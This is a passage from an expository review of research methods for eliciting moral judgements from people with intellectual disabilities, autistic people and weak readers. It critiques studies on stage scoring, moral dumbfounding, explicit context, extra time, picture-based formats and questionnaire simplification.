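This is doubtful evidence, because the psychologists chose one group with IQs below 70 and the other with IQs above 70. Comparing the groups at the same IQ therefore requires assuming that scores keep changing with IQ at a steady rate across the range between them. The natural comparison point is an IQ of about 80, and very few men can have been near it. The lack of a significant difference on promises is also weak evidence that the difference had disappeared, because the interval still includes the full original difference of 107 points.

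Even with perfect data, it would be unclear what adjusting for IQ had removed. IQ is part of the definition of an intellectual disability, and an IQ test draws on verbal comprehension as well as reasoning. If a gap disappears after the adjustment, the men may have had simpler reasons, or they may have had similar reasons and more trouble explaining them. In Lovett's terms, the adjustment removes differences in both access skills and target skills.

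The two groups may have answered in different formats. The interviewer wrote down all the answers from the men with disabilities, but two comparison men did not return questionnaires, so the comparison group evidently did some of the study on paper. If that part included the moral questions, the difference between speaking and writing could explain some of the gap.

### A low stage is not bad conduct

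Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Relationships Among Moral Reasoning, Empathy, and Distorted Cognitions*, used the same interview with 80 men in four equal groups. Among the men without intellectual disabilities, those who had been to prison or received another custodial sentence scored lower, as one might expect, averaging 289 compared with 332 for those with no known record. The pattern was reversed among the men with intellectual disabilities, where those with a custodial sentence averaged 224 and those with no known record averaged 187.

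The difference between the two groups with disabilities was especially large on questions about the law. The law-abiding men tended to say that people should obey the law because of rules, authority or punishment, which are Stage 1 reasons. Langdon and colleagues suggest that these reasons keep people out of trouble. Someone at Stage 2 thinks more about his own needs and advantage, and may decide that breaking the law is worth it.

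This explanation isn't proven. The convicted men with disabilities were living in secure hospitals, and many had probably received treatment that taught them to talk about their conduct. They also had slightly higher IQs, although the difference in total scores remained after adjusting for IQ. But *The moral reasoning abilities of men and women* (2016), which covered 68 people with intellectual disabilities, also found that offenders gave reasons that counted as more mature. It found no difference between men and women.

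Stage scores rise as children grow up and distinguish delinquent teenagers from others, and they can help a therapist who needs to know whether someone can see a situation from another person's side. But they introduce bias when people use them to decide how seriously to take a person's view. A man who firmly believes that stealing is wrong because it is against the law holds a sincere moral view, and he would probably mean the same thing by "very important" if he had a better-sounding reason.

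A more accessible question does not solve this problem. *Sociomoral Reasoning Skills during Childhood* showed children dilemmas in photographs and let them explain their decisions aloud, but still ranked the explanations by stage.

In their 2010 study, Langdon and colleagues report the stages of the men's reasons but not how many of the men called promise-keeping very important. The reliability of 0.74 therefore applies only to the level of their reasons. Their verdicts may have been more or less stable.

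Researchers can analyse spoken reasons without ranking them. In a 1982 study described in a review by Langdon and colleagues, Petrovich interviewed children with mild intellectual disabilities in two cities in what is now Serbia. She asked questions such as "What do you think is the best thing you have ever done?" and sorted the answers by theme. Younger children talked more about rules, and older ones about helping others, feelings and returning favours. The interviews recorded what the children valued, but some children could not answer, apparently because they lacked the words, and they were more reluctant to talk about bad behaviour than good.

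### Who the findings cover

All the participants in the 2010 study were white British men, and the psychologists excluded anyone they judged unable to consent. They recruited the men with disabilities through managers of support services, who may have put forward those they expected to cope. These men had an average IQ of 59 and most had mild disabilities, so the interview's good results do not show that it would work for people with more severe disabilities. A person who does not speak would need another way to answer.

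The study also rests on one theory of moral development. Other psychologists give emotion a larger role, or think people reason differently about morality and social convention. They might have asked the men different questions and would have scored the answers differently.

Later researchers have tended to use other tests. *Social-moral awareness and theory of mind in adult offenders* (2017) compared 21 male offenders and 21 non-offenders with intellectual disabilities, matched for IQ, on a new measure, the Social-Moral Awareness Test. Garcia-Molina and Rodríguez Clavell (2022), in *Moral judgements among neurotypical children, autistic children and adults with intellectual disability*, had 22 adults with intellectual disabilities and 62 children judge inappropriate behaviour. Participants judged the person and the action separately, and also how much the person was to blame. Salvano-Pardieu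 and Pennequin (2024), in *Development of Intention-Based Moral Judgement in Children and Adolescents*, examined the role of intention in the moral judgements of young people with and without intellectual disabilities.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2010 comparison with a fairer recognition measure, in which the interviewer reads out two or three short reasons and asks which is closest to the person's own. People would have to remember far less than with the recorded stories, and the measure might suit men who could answer "how important?" but had little to say when asked why.

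## Explicit context and extra time: autistic people and moral scenarios

Some people can say at once that an act is wrong but can say almost nothing about why when asked. Psychologists have studied this gap closely in autistic people. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, and many autistic people have average or high intelligence, so low general ability often can't explain the gap. Two accommodations look promising. An interviewer can state facts that a moral scenario usually leaves the reader to infer, such as what a character meant to do and who got hurt, or allow more time.

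### Judging without explaining

Grant, Boucher and colleagues (2005), in *Moral understanding in children with autism*, showed pairs of picture stories to 19 autistic children, 17 children with moderate learning difficulties and 20 typically developing children. In one pair, the first story shows Tina taking hot cookies out of the oven, and her little sister burns her hand on one while Tina isn't looking. In the other story, Michael tells his little brother that the hot cookies taste nice, to trick him, and the brother burns his hand. The children had to say who was naughtier and then why. The typically developing children were about four years younger than the others because the psychologists matched the groups on verbal ability.

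The autistic children made much the same judgements as the others. They usually blamed the child with the bad motive, and they thought it worse to hurt a person than to break a thing. But when asked to explain their judgements, they mostly retold the story, and fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the motive. The table shows how many children gave the expected judgement on all six pairs, and how many of those also gave an adequate reason every time.

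| | Autistic (19) | Learning difficulties (17) | Typically developing (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected judgement on all six pairs | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Adequate reason every time as well | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The gap was widest among the typically developing children, 11 of whom judged every pair as expected but could not justify all their judgements. Those 11 probably still had real opinions about Michael.

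Among the autistic children, explanations improved with verbal ability (a correlation of 0.66), while judgements had no clear relationship to it. Grant and colleagues also suggest that picking out the relevant facts and building a new answer from them takes more mental effort than choosing a character.

Their finding about judgements is less secure than it sounds. On the pairs where only the motive differed, the autistic children averaged 1.32 out of 2 and the typically developing children 1.65. Guessing would give an average of 1. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a real difference.

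Shulman, Guberman and colleagues (2011), in *Moral and Social Reasoning in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, compared 18 autistic and 18 typically developing young people in Israel, aged 8 to 17 and matched on age and IQ. Each looked at ten pictures of misbehaviour at school, such as hitting, stealing or eating on the floor, and said whether the behaviour was all right and why. The typically developing group more often cited a general principle, for example that people should not be aggressive. The autistic group more often gave a bare condemnation ("that is not allowed") or mentioned trouble for the culprit ("the teacher will be angry"). But nearly half of all explanations named either the damage done or a specific rule, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave these.

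*Mentalising and social problem solving in adults with Asperger's syndrome* describes earlier studies that found the same gap in autistic adolescents and adults. They noticed that a character in a story had made an embarrassing remark, but could not properly explain his behaviour or why the other person was upset.

In *Upright citizens*, a news article about the Israeli study, Rudacille (2011) asked why it matters how autistic people reach their moral judgements if the judgements are right. One answer is that a listener who knows the reason for a judgement can tell which other situations it applies to. A boy who objects to hitting only because the teacher will be angry may not object when the teacher is out of the room.

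An interviewer can find out whether someone thinks an act is wrong even when an authority allows it, without asking them to explain why. Shulman and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which the psychologist James Blair asked autistic children yes-or-no questions about whether an act was acceptable, how serious it was, and whether that depended on what someone in authority allowed. The children distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. So a child who says hitting is wrong because "the teacher will be angry" may still think it would be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

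The Israeli groups did differ in one kind of verdict, with the autistic participants more inclined to say that breaches of convention, such as eating on the floor, would be wrong everywhere. Shulman and colleagues call this inflexibility, and it may be. But they had asked whether the behaviour would be all right "in any other situation, such as at home", and a person has to think of a suitable situation before saying yes. Someone who would eat on the ground at a picnic may answer no because they haven't thought of a picnic. The interviewer could check for this by mentioning a picnic.

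### Moral dumbfounding

Fluent adults also run out of reasons. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) told American students stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts. In the best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged each reason the students gave for condemning this. If a student mentioned the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Many students abandoned one reason after another and still insisted that the act was wrong.

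Haidt concluded that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. On this account, the students had a view. They kept it under pressure from someone who argued better than they did, which a person who was guessing probably wouldn't have done.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most of these people did have reasons. They found that many participants did not believe the act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, and the interviewer could not refute that by showing that nobody had suffered. After excluding everyone who held either kind of reason, Royzman and colleagues found almost no cases of dumbfounding. They also thought the interview put people under social pressure to concede points they did not accept.

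McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, replied that people can endorse a reason on a list without having based their judgement on it. They therefore counted a reason only if the participant had also given it in an open answer, and they again found dumbfounding. In further studies, few people applied the reason consistently to other cases.

Requiring people to put a reason into words makes some sense for fluent speakers, but it treats anyone who can't state a reason as not having one. That includes an autistic respondent who recognises his reason as soon as he sees it but could not have written it himself. The consistency check is fairer to him. If he objects to Julie and Mark because of the risk to their relationship, he should also have doubts about other acts that carry a similar risk, and he can show this by answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

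Failing to give a reason is therefore poor evidence that a person, autistic or not, has no view. Repeating the question later and varying the case would give better evidence. Listeners may also judge by demeanour, as the draft boards did. Maras, Marshall and Sands (2018), in *Mock Juror Perceptions of Credibility and Culpability in an Autistic Defendant*, found that mock jurors rated a defendant as more honest when they knew he was autistic.

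### Stating the intention and the harm

In *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System*, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explicit context. They gave 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults criminal scenarios, sometimes with information about intent and harm and sometimes without, and asked them to explain why the behaviour was or was not wrong. The researchers scored the explanations by how much information about intent and harm they contained.

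The autistic participants scored lower overall, but the gap was smaller when the scenario stated the harm. When it stated neither intent nor harm, there was weaker evidence of a difference between the groups. Contrary to the psychologists' prediction, theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, did not account for the difference in that condition.

Explicit information about harm seems to have helped, roughly as the interaction hypothesis predicts, although a gap can also narrow because the other group does worse. It is less clear what the information helped people to do. Suppose, to invent an example, that one version of a scenario reads, "A man takes a bicycle from outside a shop", and another adds that he knows it isn't his and that the owner has to walk home in the dark. A respondent who answers "it's stealing" has condemned the theft but mentioned neither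 intent nor harm. If he does better with the longer version, he may not have thought of the harm before, he may have thought it too obvious to mention, or he may simply have borrowed the wording. Grant and colleagues gave children no credit for retelling the story, but when the score depends on mentioning harm, retelling a story that includes it could raise the score.

Kernahan and colleagues suggest that autistic people may not consider intent or potential harm when they do something illegal. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the scores measure what people included in an explanation, and people leave out much that they have considered.

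In court, the added information would be a modification, because judging whether a defendant understood that he was doing wrong requires finding out whether he could foresee the harm on his own. A researcher who wants to know whether people condemn an act that causes a certain harm can reasonably tell everyone about the harm, but she has to word it carefully. The detail about walking home in the dark invites sympathy and may make the theft seem worse to readers who already understood that the owner lost a bicycle. A plainer sentence, such as "the owner did not get it back", would reduce that risk.

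### Why results differ from task to task

Autistic and non-autistic people seem to disagree most about accidents. Moran and colleagues (2011) found that autistic adults differed from others only in judging accidental harm, where they relied more on the bad outcome. The researchers concluded that autistic adults have difficulty combining information about a person's beliefs and intentions with the rest of the case.

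The children in Grant and colleagues' study usually excused Tina, and the design may have helped. Both stories stayed in view, and the captions stated how each character felt about what had happened. Before judging, each child answered questions such as whether a boy had been trying to hit a window. The child then only had to compare two characters. Moran and colleagues also told participants what the person believed, so stating the intention may not be enough if people still have to weigh it against a terrible outcome and give a rating on a scale. The two studies also differed in the participants' ages and the severity of the harm, so this explanation needs a direct test.

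*Mind perception and moral judgment in autism* (2018), by the Tokyo psychologists Akechi, Kikuchi and colleagues, addresses the theory that autistic people's social difficulties come from lacking a theory of mind. In a related experiment, described in the project report *Mind perception and morality* (Hasegawa, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2018) by some of the same researchers, autistic and non-autistic participants rated how unforgivable they found four kinds of act. The non-autistic group was harsher about failed attempts to harm someone, while the autistic group was harsher about accidents and about deliberate destruction that caused nobody any pain.

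Their ratings of accidents and failed attempts fit the idea that autistic people give more weight to outcomes. The destruction result fits less well, because the person meant to do it, and it would need a separate explanation if autistic people simply overlook intentions.

Rajerison and colleagues (2025), in *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, gave six dilemmas to 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults. The two groups mostly made the same decisions, but they again differed over an accident, this time on how acceptable the action was in a dilemma about an accidental collision. Their justifications differed in four of the six dilemmas, so the gap between judging and explaining appeared here too, although different reasons are not necessarily worse.

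A harsher view of accidents may be sincere. Many people think that someone who causes an injury should have been more careful, and negligence law rests on much the same idea. But a sincere difference can be hard to detect when a scenario leaves open whether the person could have prevented the accident. If autistic readers assume it was preventable and other readers assume it was not, they are judging different cases. Adding a sentence to settle this would help here too.

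Results also vary for the dilemma in which a person can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives. Patil and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, found that 17 autistic adults made much the same choices as 17 non-autistic adults in dilemmas of this kind. But Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2012), in *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, found that autistic adults made the utilitarian choice more often. Labusch, Perea and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Moral Judgments in Impersonal and Personal Dilemmas*, tested 66 autistic and 61 typically developing children and teenagers, and cite a small study of adolescents by Schaller and colleagues. The table gives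 the percentages who chose to push.

| Study | Age group | Autistic | Non-autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleichgerrcht and colleagues | Adults | 36% | 14% |
| Schaller and colleagues | 14 to 18 | 20% | 9% |
| Labusch and colleagues | 6 to 18 | 92% | 39% |

Age explains part of the variation. In Labusch and colleagues' study, the youngest children in both groups usually chose to push. Typically developing children became much less willing as they got older, and autistic children changed more slowly. But age can hardly be the whole explanation, because the autistic teenagers in the smaller study were far less willing to push than Labusch and colleagues' autistic participants. (With only 16 autistic and 22 typically developing adolescents, the difference between 20% and 9% was not statistically significant.)

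Patil and colleagues offer another explanation. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing their own feelings. In their study, people with stronger autistic traits felt more distress in tense social situations and were less willing to sacrifice someone. People with stronger alexithymic traits felt less concern for the victim and were more willing to do so. If so, the two tendencies can cancel out in one sample and not in another. But 17 people are very few for separating two overlapping traits. Brewer, Marsh and colleagues also give some reason for doubt. They matched autistic and non-autistic people for alexithymia and had them judge whether emotive statements were morally acceptable. Alexithymia predicted only the non-autistic people's judgements.

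Some differences between autistic and non-autistic people appear even when participants don't have to explain their answers. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, asked adults to rate how relevant 30 considerations were to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In both a small in-person sample and an online sample of 443, autistic participants gave less weight than others did to values such as loyalty, authority and purity, relative to care and fairness. This difference remained after the psychologists adjusted for political views.

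Trouble putting reasons into words cannot explain a difference on a rating scale, although people may interpret the items differently. The difference probably reflects, at least in part, a real difference in values. So researchers shouldn't judge an accommodation by whether it makes autistic people's answers look like everyone else's.

The result also casts doubt on what researchers infer from spoken reasons. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (2022) mentions studies in which autistic young people emphasized authority and rules more than abstract principles, and suggests that they may care more about authority. The adults who rated authority directly gave it less weight. Age may explain the difference, but children who mention the teacher's anger may also be giving the reason easiest to say.

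### Deficit or superior rationality

Researchers have described much the same answers both as a sign of impairment and as a sign of better reasoning. The case for impairment rests mainly on how autistic people judge accidents. Labusch and colleagues add that the autistic young people who made utilitarian choices tended to have more difficulty with social interaction, and they propose this as a target for therapy. Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found that autistic adults who made such choices were less able to infer what other people were thinking.

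Labusch and colleagues also describe the opposite claim, which they call the "enhanced rationality" hypothesis. A 2021 review by Rozenkrantz and colleagues suggested that autistic people decide more rationally than others, including in emotional moral scenarios. On that view, someone who pushes the man off the footbridge has resisted an emotional reaction and counted the lives correctly.

Each side has to assume an answer to the dilemma, because the autistic participants look insensitive only if pushing the man is wrong and clear-headed only if it is right. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades without agreeing. The participants don't fit the picture of cool calculation very well either. Those in Labusch and colleagues' study who chose to push thought this more appropriate than the typically developing children did, but felt less calm about it. In Gleichgerrcht and colleagues'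 study, however, autistic adults reported weaker emotional reactions than the comparison group.

*Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively in their reasoning* (2024) reports that autistic participants described their own reasoning differently than non-autistic participants did, but performed no differently. This is a reason to doubt that autistic people reason better in general. The study was about general reasoning, so it applies to moral judgement only by analogy.

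The same paper describes an experiment on moral judgement as suggesting that autistic people take a more rational approach. Young people read three lines about each of two children, covering the child's character, what the child did and the result, and then decided which child was better or worse. Autistic participants relied more consistently on behaviour, while others tended to use both behaviour and character. But it isn't obviously rational to ignore character when the question is which child is better. Sticking to one kind of information may also be a sensible way to simplify a complicated task.

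Studies also give little support to the claim that autistic people have a general moral deficit. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* reviews studies of simple cases, in which autistic and typically developing people showed the same basic understanding of right and wrong. In harder cases the evidence is mixed. *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* (2026) describes a study in which autistic children with weaker theory of mind could still detect a character's immoral intention, though those who completely failed the theory of mind test judged rule-breaking more rigidly.

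### Extra time

Extra time could change people's answers, even though it adds nothing to the scenario and so looks like a safer accommodation than explicit context. According to an influential theory, people first feel an emotional aversion to pushing the man in the footbridge case, and overriding it takes slower reasoning. If so, respondents given more time would be more likely to favor pushing him.

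Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found some support for this. People who had to answer quickly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, but only in dilemmas involving severe and direct harm. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer quickly and others had to wait before answering, but this made no detectable difference to their moral judgements.

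In a 2024 meta-analysis, Rehren pooled published experiments that used time limits or other methods to encourage or prevent reflection. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts but was not statistically significant, even in the dilemmas where it should be clearest. However, an average can miss changes that cancel out, such as when ten people change their minds in one direction and ten in the other.

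In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) could see these individual changes because they asked each person twice. Participants first answered under a tight deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little chance to reflect. They then answered the same dilemma again with no time limit. Most people who chose to sacrifice one person after reflecting had already made that choice in their first answer. It seems that people often have both reactions from the start, and that extra time usually leaves the stronger one in place.

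When someone changes his answer, the experiment cannot show which answer is his real view. He may have corrected a misreading, remembered something important, or concluded that the researcher was dissatisfied with his first answer. Asking him again a week later, without a deadline, would help, because the slower answer is more likely to be his settled view if he repeats it.

There is little evidence on whether extra time affects autistic people's answers. Rajerison and colleagues asked participants to answer each dilemma both immediately and after 20 seconds of reflection. The groups made mostly the same decisions in both conditions, except in their immediate answers to the dilemma about whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. This suggests that demanding quick answers may occasionally create a difference that disappears with a little time, but a single exception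 among so many comparisons could also be chance.

None of these experiments tests extra time as an accommodation. They test whether reflection overrides a gut reaction, and they measure time in seconds or minutes. Someone who reads slowly needs time to understand the question before reacting to it. Marta needed perhaps ten minutes for the memory of the hospital to come back. A strict time limit also excludes the people who most need longer, because anyone who misses the deadline gives no answer.

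It is reasonable to let everyone take as long as they like, since the best evidence suggests that this won't change the overall results much. In an interview, this also means not interrupting silences. Twenty seconds of silence feels very long to an interviewer, who may rephrase the question just as the respondent is about to answer the first version. The interviewer could instead wait for an answer, write it down, and ask whether the respondent would like to think further. If the second answer differs, the interviewer can write that down too and ask which one the respondent stands by.

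## Pictures and simplified text

Simpler words and pictures are the usual accommodations for people who read poorly or lose track of long sentences, since extra time is little use to someone who can't follow the question. Pictures can help a person understand a question, and they can also give her something to point at, sort or tear up instead of speaking. Most guidelines assume that pictures help people understand, although the evidence for this is poor.

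### One question in three formats

Easy Read is a style of writing for people with very limited reading skills. Kooijmans distinguishes it from plain language, which is meant for intermediate readers (level B1 on the European scale of language ability). Easy Read is meant for readers at A2 or A1, the two lowest levels. It uses short sentences and common words, usually with pictures. The rules vary between countries and organisations, and most include little advice on which pictures to choose, although the German guidelines come with a library of line drawings.

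Talking Mats is a way of answering with picture symbols. The interviewer lays out a mat with a short scale along the top, for example from "important" to "not important", and hands over one picture card at a time. The person puts each card under the part of the scale that fits their view and can move it later. At the end, the two can look over all the answers together.

Here is how each format might put the question that defeated Marta.

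| Format | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | "How important is it to keep a promise made to a friend, where this is possible, and why?" | She ticks a box and writes a reason. |
| Easy Read | "You made a promise to a friend. You can keep it. How important is it to keep it?" Then: "Why do you think that?" | She ticks "very important", "a bit important" or "not important", and writes or says a reason. |
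| Talking Mats | Cards for keeping a promise, telling the truth and helping your family, with the question "Where does this one go?" | She places each card on the mat, and the interviewer asks about her choices. |

The Easy Read version leaves out "where this is possible", the phrase Marta misread. The mat removes almost all the reading and writing but puts the promise next to other cards, so she may move it down just because telling the truth seems more important.

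A promise is also hard to draw. A picture of two people shaking hands could show them closing a deal or saying hello. A picture of a woman waiting alone outside a hospital is easier to understand, but it shows what happens when a friend breaks a promise, which is half of Marta's reason. Researchers who draw whole dilemmas in icons have the same difficulty.

### Talking about death with boxes and a washing line

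People with intellectual disabilities are seldom asked how they want to be cared for when they are dying. In *Co-Designing a Toolkit of Approaches and Resources for End-of-Life Care Planning*, Tuffrey-Wijne, Bruun and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 52 studies of end-of-life care for this group. Of the almost 3,000 participants, about 1% had intellectual disabilities and 97% were health and social care professionals. Easy-read planning documents exist, but the team found no evidence that they help in practice. The researchers gave most of them low scores for qualities such as rigour and suitability, but still shortlisted four because they thought they would be useful.

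For the same project, the team ran focus groups with 19 adults with intellectual disabilities, aged 20 to 60, described in *Using Non‐Standard Research Methods to Explore the Perspectives of People With Intellectual* (Tuffrey‐Wijne, Bruun and Anderson‐Kittow, 2026). Each of the four groups, one of them online, met for two sessions of two hours. Support workers who knew the participants came too, and researchers with intellectual disabilities helped to run every group. The team had planned to include ordinary open questions, but these produced no useful answers in pilot groups, so it turned nearly everything into a game.

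People in each group began by throwing a soft toy to each other while calling out names. Then everyone, including the researchers, put on a hat if they liked Abba or had come by bus. Only the last question in the hat game, whether they had ever been to a funeral, was related to death, and every person in every group put on a hat. The participants then looked at pictures from a story about Bob, who is terminally ill.

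In the Box Game, each participant received a set of captioned pictures and three coloured boxes. The green box had a smiling face and a thumbs-up for yes, the red one a sad face and a thumbs-down for no, and the blue one a frowning, thinking face for not sure. Each picture completed the question "Would you be happy to talk with someone about…" with a topic, such as who would visit, who would speak for them, whether to have an operation, or planning the funeral. A researcher or support worker sat with each person and wrote any comments on the card.

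One participant put the funeral card in the "no" box because it was "not for me yet", but put "What will happen when I die" in the "yes" box and said that a carer would help with choosing. Someone who was agreeing with everything would not have split the cards this way. Another participant didn't want to put the pictures in any box, even the "no" box, so the researchers fetched a bin. She ripped up a picture and threw it away, and the bin became a regular part of the game.

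For the Washing Line Game, the researchers hung a line across the room and pegged up eleven pictures of Bob's life, from childhood to his funeral, including moving into his own home, seeing a doctor and going into hospital. The participants then pegged each picture from the Box Game at the point in Bob's life when they thought people should start thinking and talking about what it showed. Most chose a point before Bob was very ill, either before he saw the doctor or around the time he was in hospital.

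Most of these questions are about preferences for one's own care, so they are not strictly moral questions. The washing line comes closer because it is about what people in general should do. The participants seem to have distinguished between the two. They thought that Bob should plan before he became very ill, but most of them felt that they had not reached that point themselves. One young man, whose support staff had already asked about his plan, told them, "I haven't thought how I'm going to live yet!" During the washing line discussion, he also raised a serious objection to early planning when he wondered what would happen if he got to 79 and no longer wanted what he had put down at 29.

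### From torn cards to findings

The team analysed what people said and did while choosing, rather than counting the cards in each box or measuring positions on the line. They organised this material in a grid with a row for each focus group and a column for each theme, such as who should be involved in planning. Researchers normally fill in a grid like this by going through transcripts line by line. Tuffrey‐Wijne and colleagues thought that transcripts left out too much, so they wrote a summary in each cell based mostly on discussions held straight after each group and again later. Colleagues with intellectual disabilities took part in these discussions.

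This approach lets researchers take account of silences and gestures, but it leaves them a lot of room to interpret the gestures. The woman who put all her pictures in the bin kept saying that she did not want to talk about dying. She sometimes sat by the door, but she turned down an offer to leave, came back for the second session and had plenty to say about Bob. She refused to discuss "What I want to do before I die" but was keen to answer when the researchers changed it to "What I want to do when I am still alive". With a questionnaire, they would have recorded a refusal, but the new wording let her say what she wanted and hardly changed what they were asking.

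The researchers went further and concluded from her actions that she was keen to engage with important decisions about her life. That may be right, since she did stay. But she may also have meant exactly what she said about dying, and stayed because she enjoyed the company. When researchers set a person's behaviour against her words, they risk replacing her view with one of their own that they find more interesting.

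In another case, everyone in one group said they already had a "circle of support", meaning people who would help them make decisions. The team took this to mean that they knew whom they would want, and labelled it in the grid as the team's interpretation. The label is useful because it lets readers disagree with the interpretation. A direct question, such as "Do these people know you have chosen them?", might have shown whether it was right.

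Tuffrey‐Wijne and colleagues define validity as grounds for confidence that their interpretations match the participants' experiences. They reject the idea that researchers can find an objective truth here and verify it independently. They argue that any activity can be a valid way to collect data if it fits the study's approach and has a clear rationale, people with intellectual disabilities help develop and test it, and the researchers describe clearly how they analysed the results. They took their findings to an advisory group of 24 people, three of whom had intellectual disabilities, and then to groups designing a planning toolkit. Five of the original participants joined one of those groups and saw film of their own sessions.

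A team could take all these sensible precautions and still misread someone. The five who returned were well placed to notice mistakes about themselves, but the researchers had picked people who had been highly engaged, which left out anyone whose silence they might have misunderstood. Repeating the games a few weeks later or rephrasing the questions would be a stronger test. Such tests are rare in this field. Bruland, York and Wilkens (2024), in *Research Methods for Questioning People with Intellectual Disabilities*, found 36 relevant publications, only four of which were quantitative.

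The games also require some speech and the ability to give informed consent. People with severe or profound intellectual disabilities could not take part, and the wider project included them only through proxy reports from relatives and support workers.

### Whether pictures help people understand

Kooijmans and colleagues searched for experiments in which adults with reading difficulties read an easy text with or without pictures and then answered comprehension questions. They found eight experiments, with 13 comparisons between them, and pooled the results in a meta-analysis. The average effect of pictures on comprehension was g = 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

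Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a comprehension test is 10 marks, a g of 0.14 means that readers with pictures scored 1.4 marks higher on average than those without. About 55% of the readers with pictures would beat the average reader without them, compared with 50% if pictures made no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.36, so the true effect on this test could plausibly be anything from a loss of about one mark to a gain of nearly four.

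| Readers | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.36 |
| With aphasia (language loss, usually after a stroke) | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
| With intellectual disabilities | −0.16 | −0.57 to 0.25 |
| With low literacy in a second language | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.72 |

The last row comes closest to Marta's situation. Its result looks encouraging but rests on a single study of 60 patients reading medicine labels and leaflets. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant either. Kooijmans also tested whether a moderate effect (0.5 or more in either direction) might have been missed because the samples were small, and concluded that this was unlikely for readers with aphasia or with intellectual disabilities. A smaller benefit is still possible.

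Several of the experiments were unlikely to detect a benefit. In one, the researchers illustrated the answer options but not the passage. In the medicine study, many of the comprehension questions were about passages that had no picture in either version. Another experiment tested memory as well as comprehension, because people had to remember the text to answer. Only the medicine researchers had tested their pictures with the kind of people who would use them. Others chose drawings or photographs from an internet image search. When Kooijmans left out the two studies with the highest risk of bias, the average effect fell to 0.07.

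Three of the four aphasia studies either excluded more severely affected people at the start or later dropped those who read too poorly, so they left out some of the people who most needed help. Earlier research on health information suggests that pictures may help weaker readers more. In one of the pooled experiments, with 19 adults with intellectual disabilities, symbols did improve comprehension, and the weaker readers gained most. Familiarity with the symbols also helped.

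But pictures can also do the most harm to the weakest readers. Kooijmans warns that someone who can't follow a text may guess its meaning from the picture, get it wrong, and believe they have understood. Processing words and pictures together may also overload people with poor working memory. The benefits and harms of pictures could both be real and cancel out in an average.

The meta-analysis compared easy text with and without pictures, so its result is not evidence against simplifying the words. The texts may already have been so simple that pictures could add little. The result also doesn't directly apply to the boxes and the washing line, where people used pictures mainly to answer. Every experiment tested how well people understood a text, using questions with right answers, so none shows whether pictures help or hinder people in answering a moral question.

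### Rewriting a questionnaire

The evidence for simpler wording is stronger, although it also comes from studies that asked about skills and feelings rather than moral views. In the loneliness study by Stancliffe and colleagues (2014), far more people could answer the accessible measure, but this result doesn't show which change helped or whether the extra answers were accurate. When Kooijmans and colleagues adapted their questionnaire on everyday skills, they interviewed people about each question, which gives a better idea of the problems people have with the wording.

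The original instructions were 331 words long in Dutch. When participants put them in their own words, they mentioned on average two of the ten main points, and nobody mentioned more than four. To use the answer scale, they had to combine whether they could do something, whether they needed help or reminders, and how often they did it when needed. Most answered only how often they did it.

Some of the misreadings affected questions close to morality. One item was "I refrain from saying or doing things that might embarrass or hurt others." A man who never hurts anyone should have answered "always", but he put "never", so his answer meant the opposite of what he intended. Another item asked about showing sympathy when people are "sad or upset". One participant would comfort a sad person but was afraid that an upset one might punch him. The Dutch phrase for weighing pros and cons made someone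 think of cooking.

Participants often ignored words they did not know and guessed the question's meaning from the rest, usually without asking. Sometimes they guessed correctly. One man did not know what a supervisor was but understood that the question was about getting help with problems at work. An interviewer who watches for puzzled faces will miss many wrong guesses, because the people making them do not feel puzzled.

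The researchers then simplified the wording and split the answer into two steps. Participants generally found the new version easier, though 2 of the 19 in the second round still struggled with the instructions, mainly because the scoring was elaborate.

*Adapting the EQ-5D-3L for adults with mild to moderate learning disabilities* (O'Dwyer, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that began with 14 carers and supporters. They went through a standard health questionnaire aloud, imagining that they were completing it with someone they knew. One worried that people might take "confined to bed" to mean that staff had sent them to bed early. The same interviewee pointed out that someone may miss swimming because nobody is free to take him, not because of his health. Ten of the 14 recommended pictures. Carers can spot problems that researchers might miss, but they can also be wrong about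 what will confuse someone else, so the team later consulted adults with learning disabilities as well.

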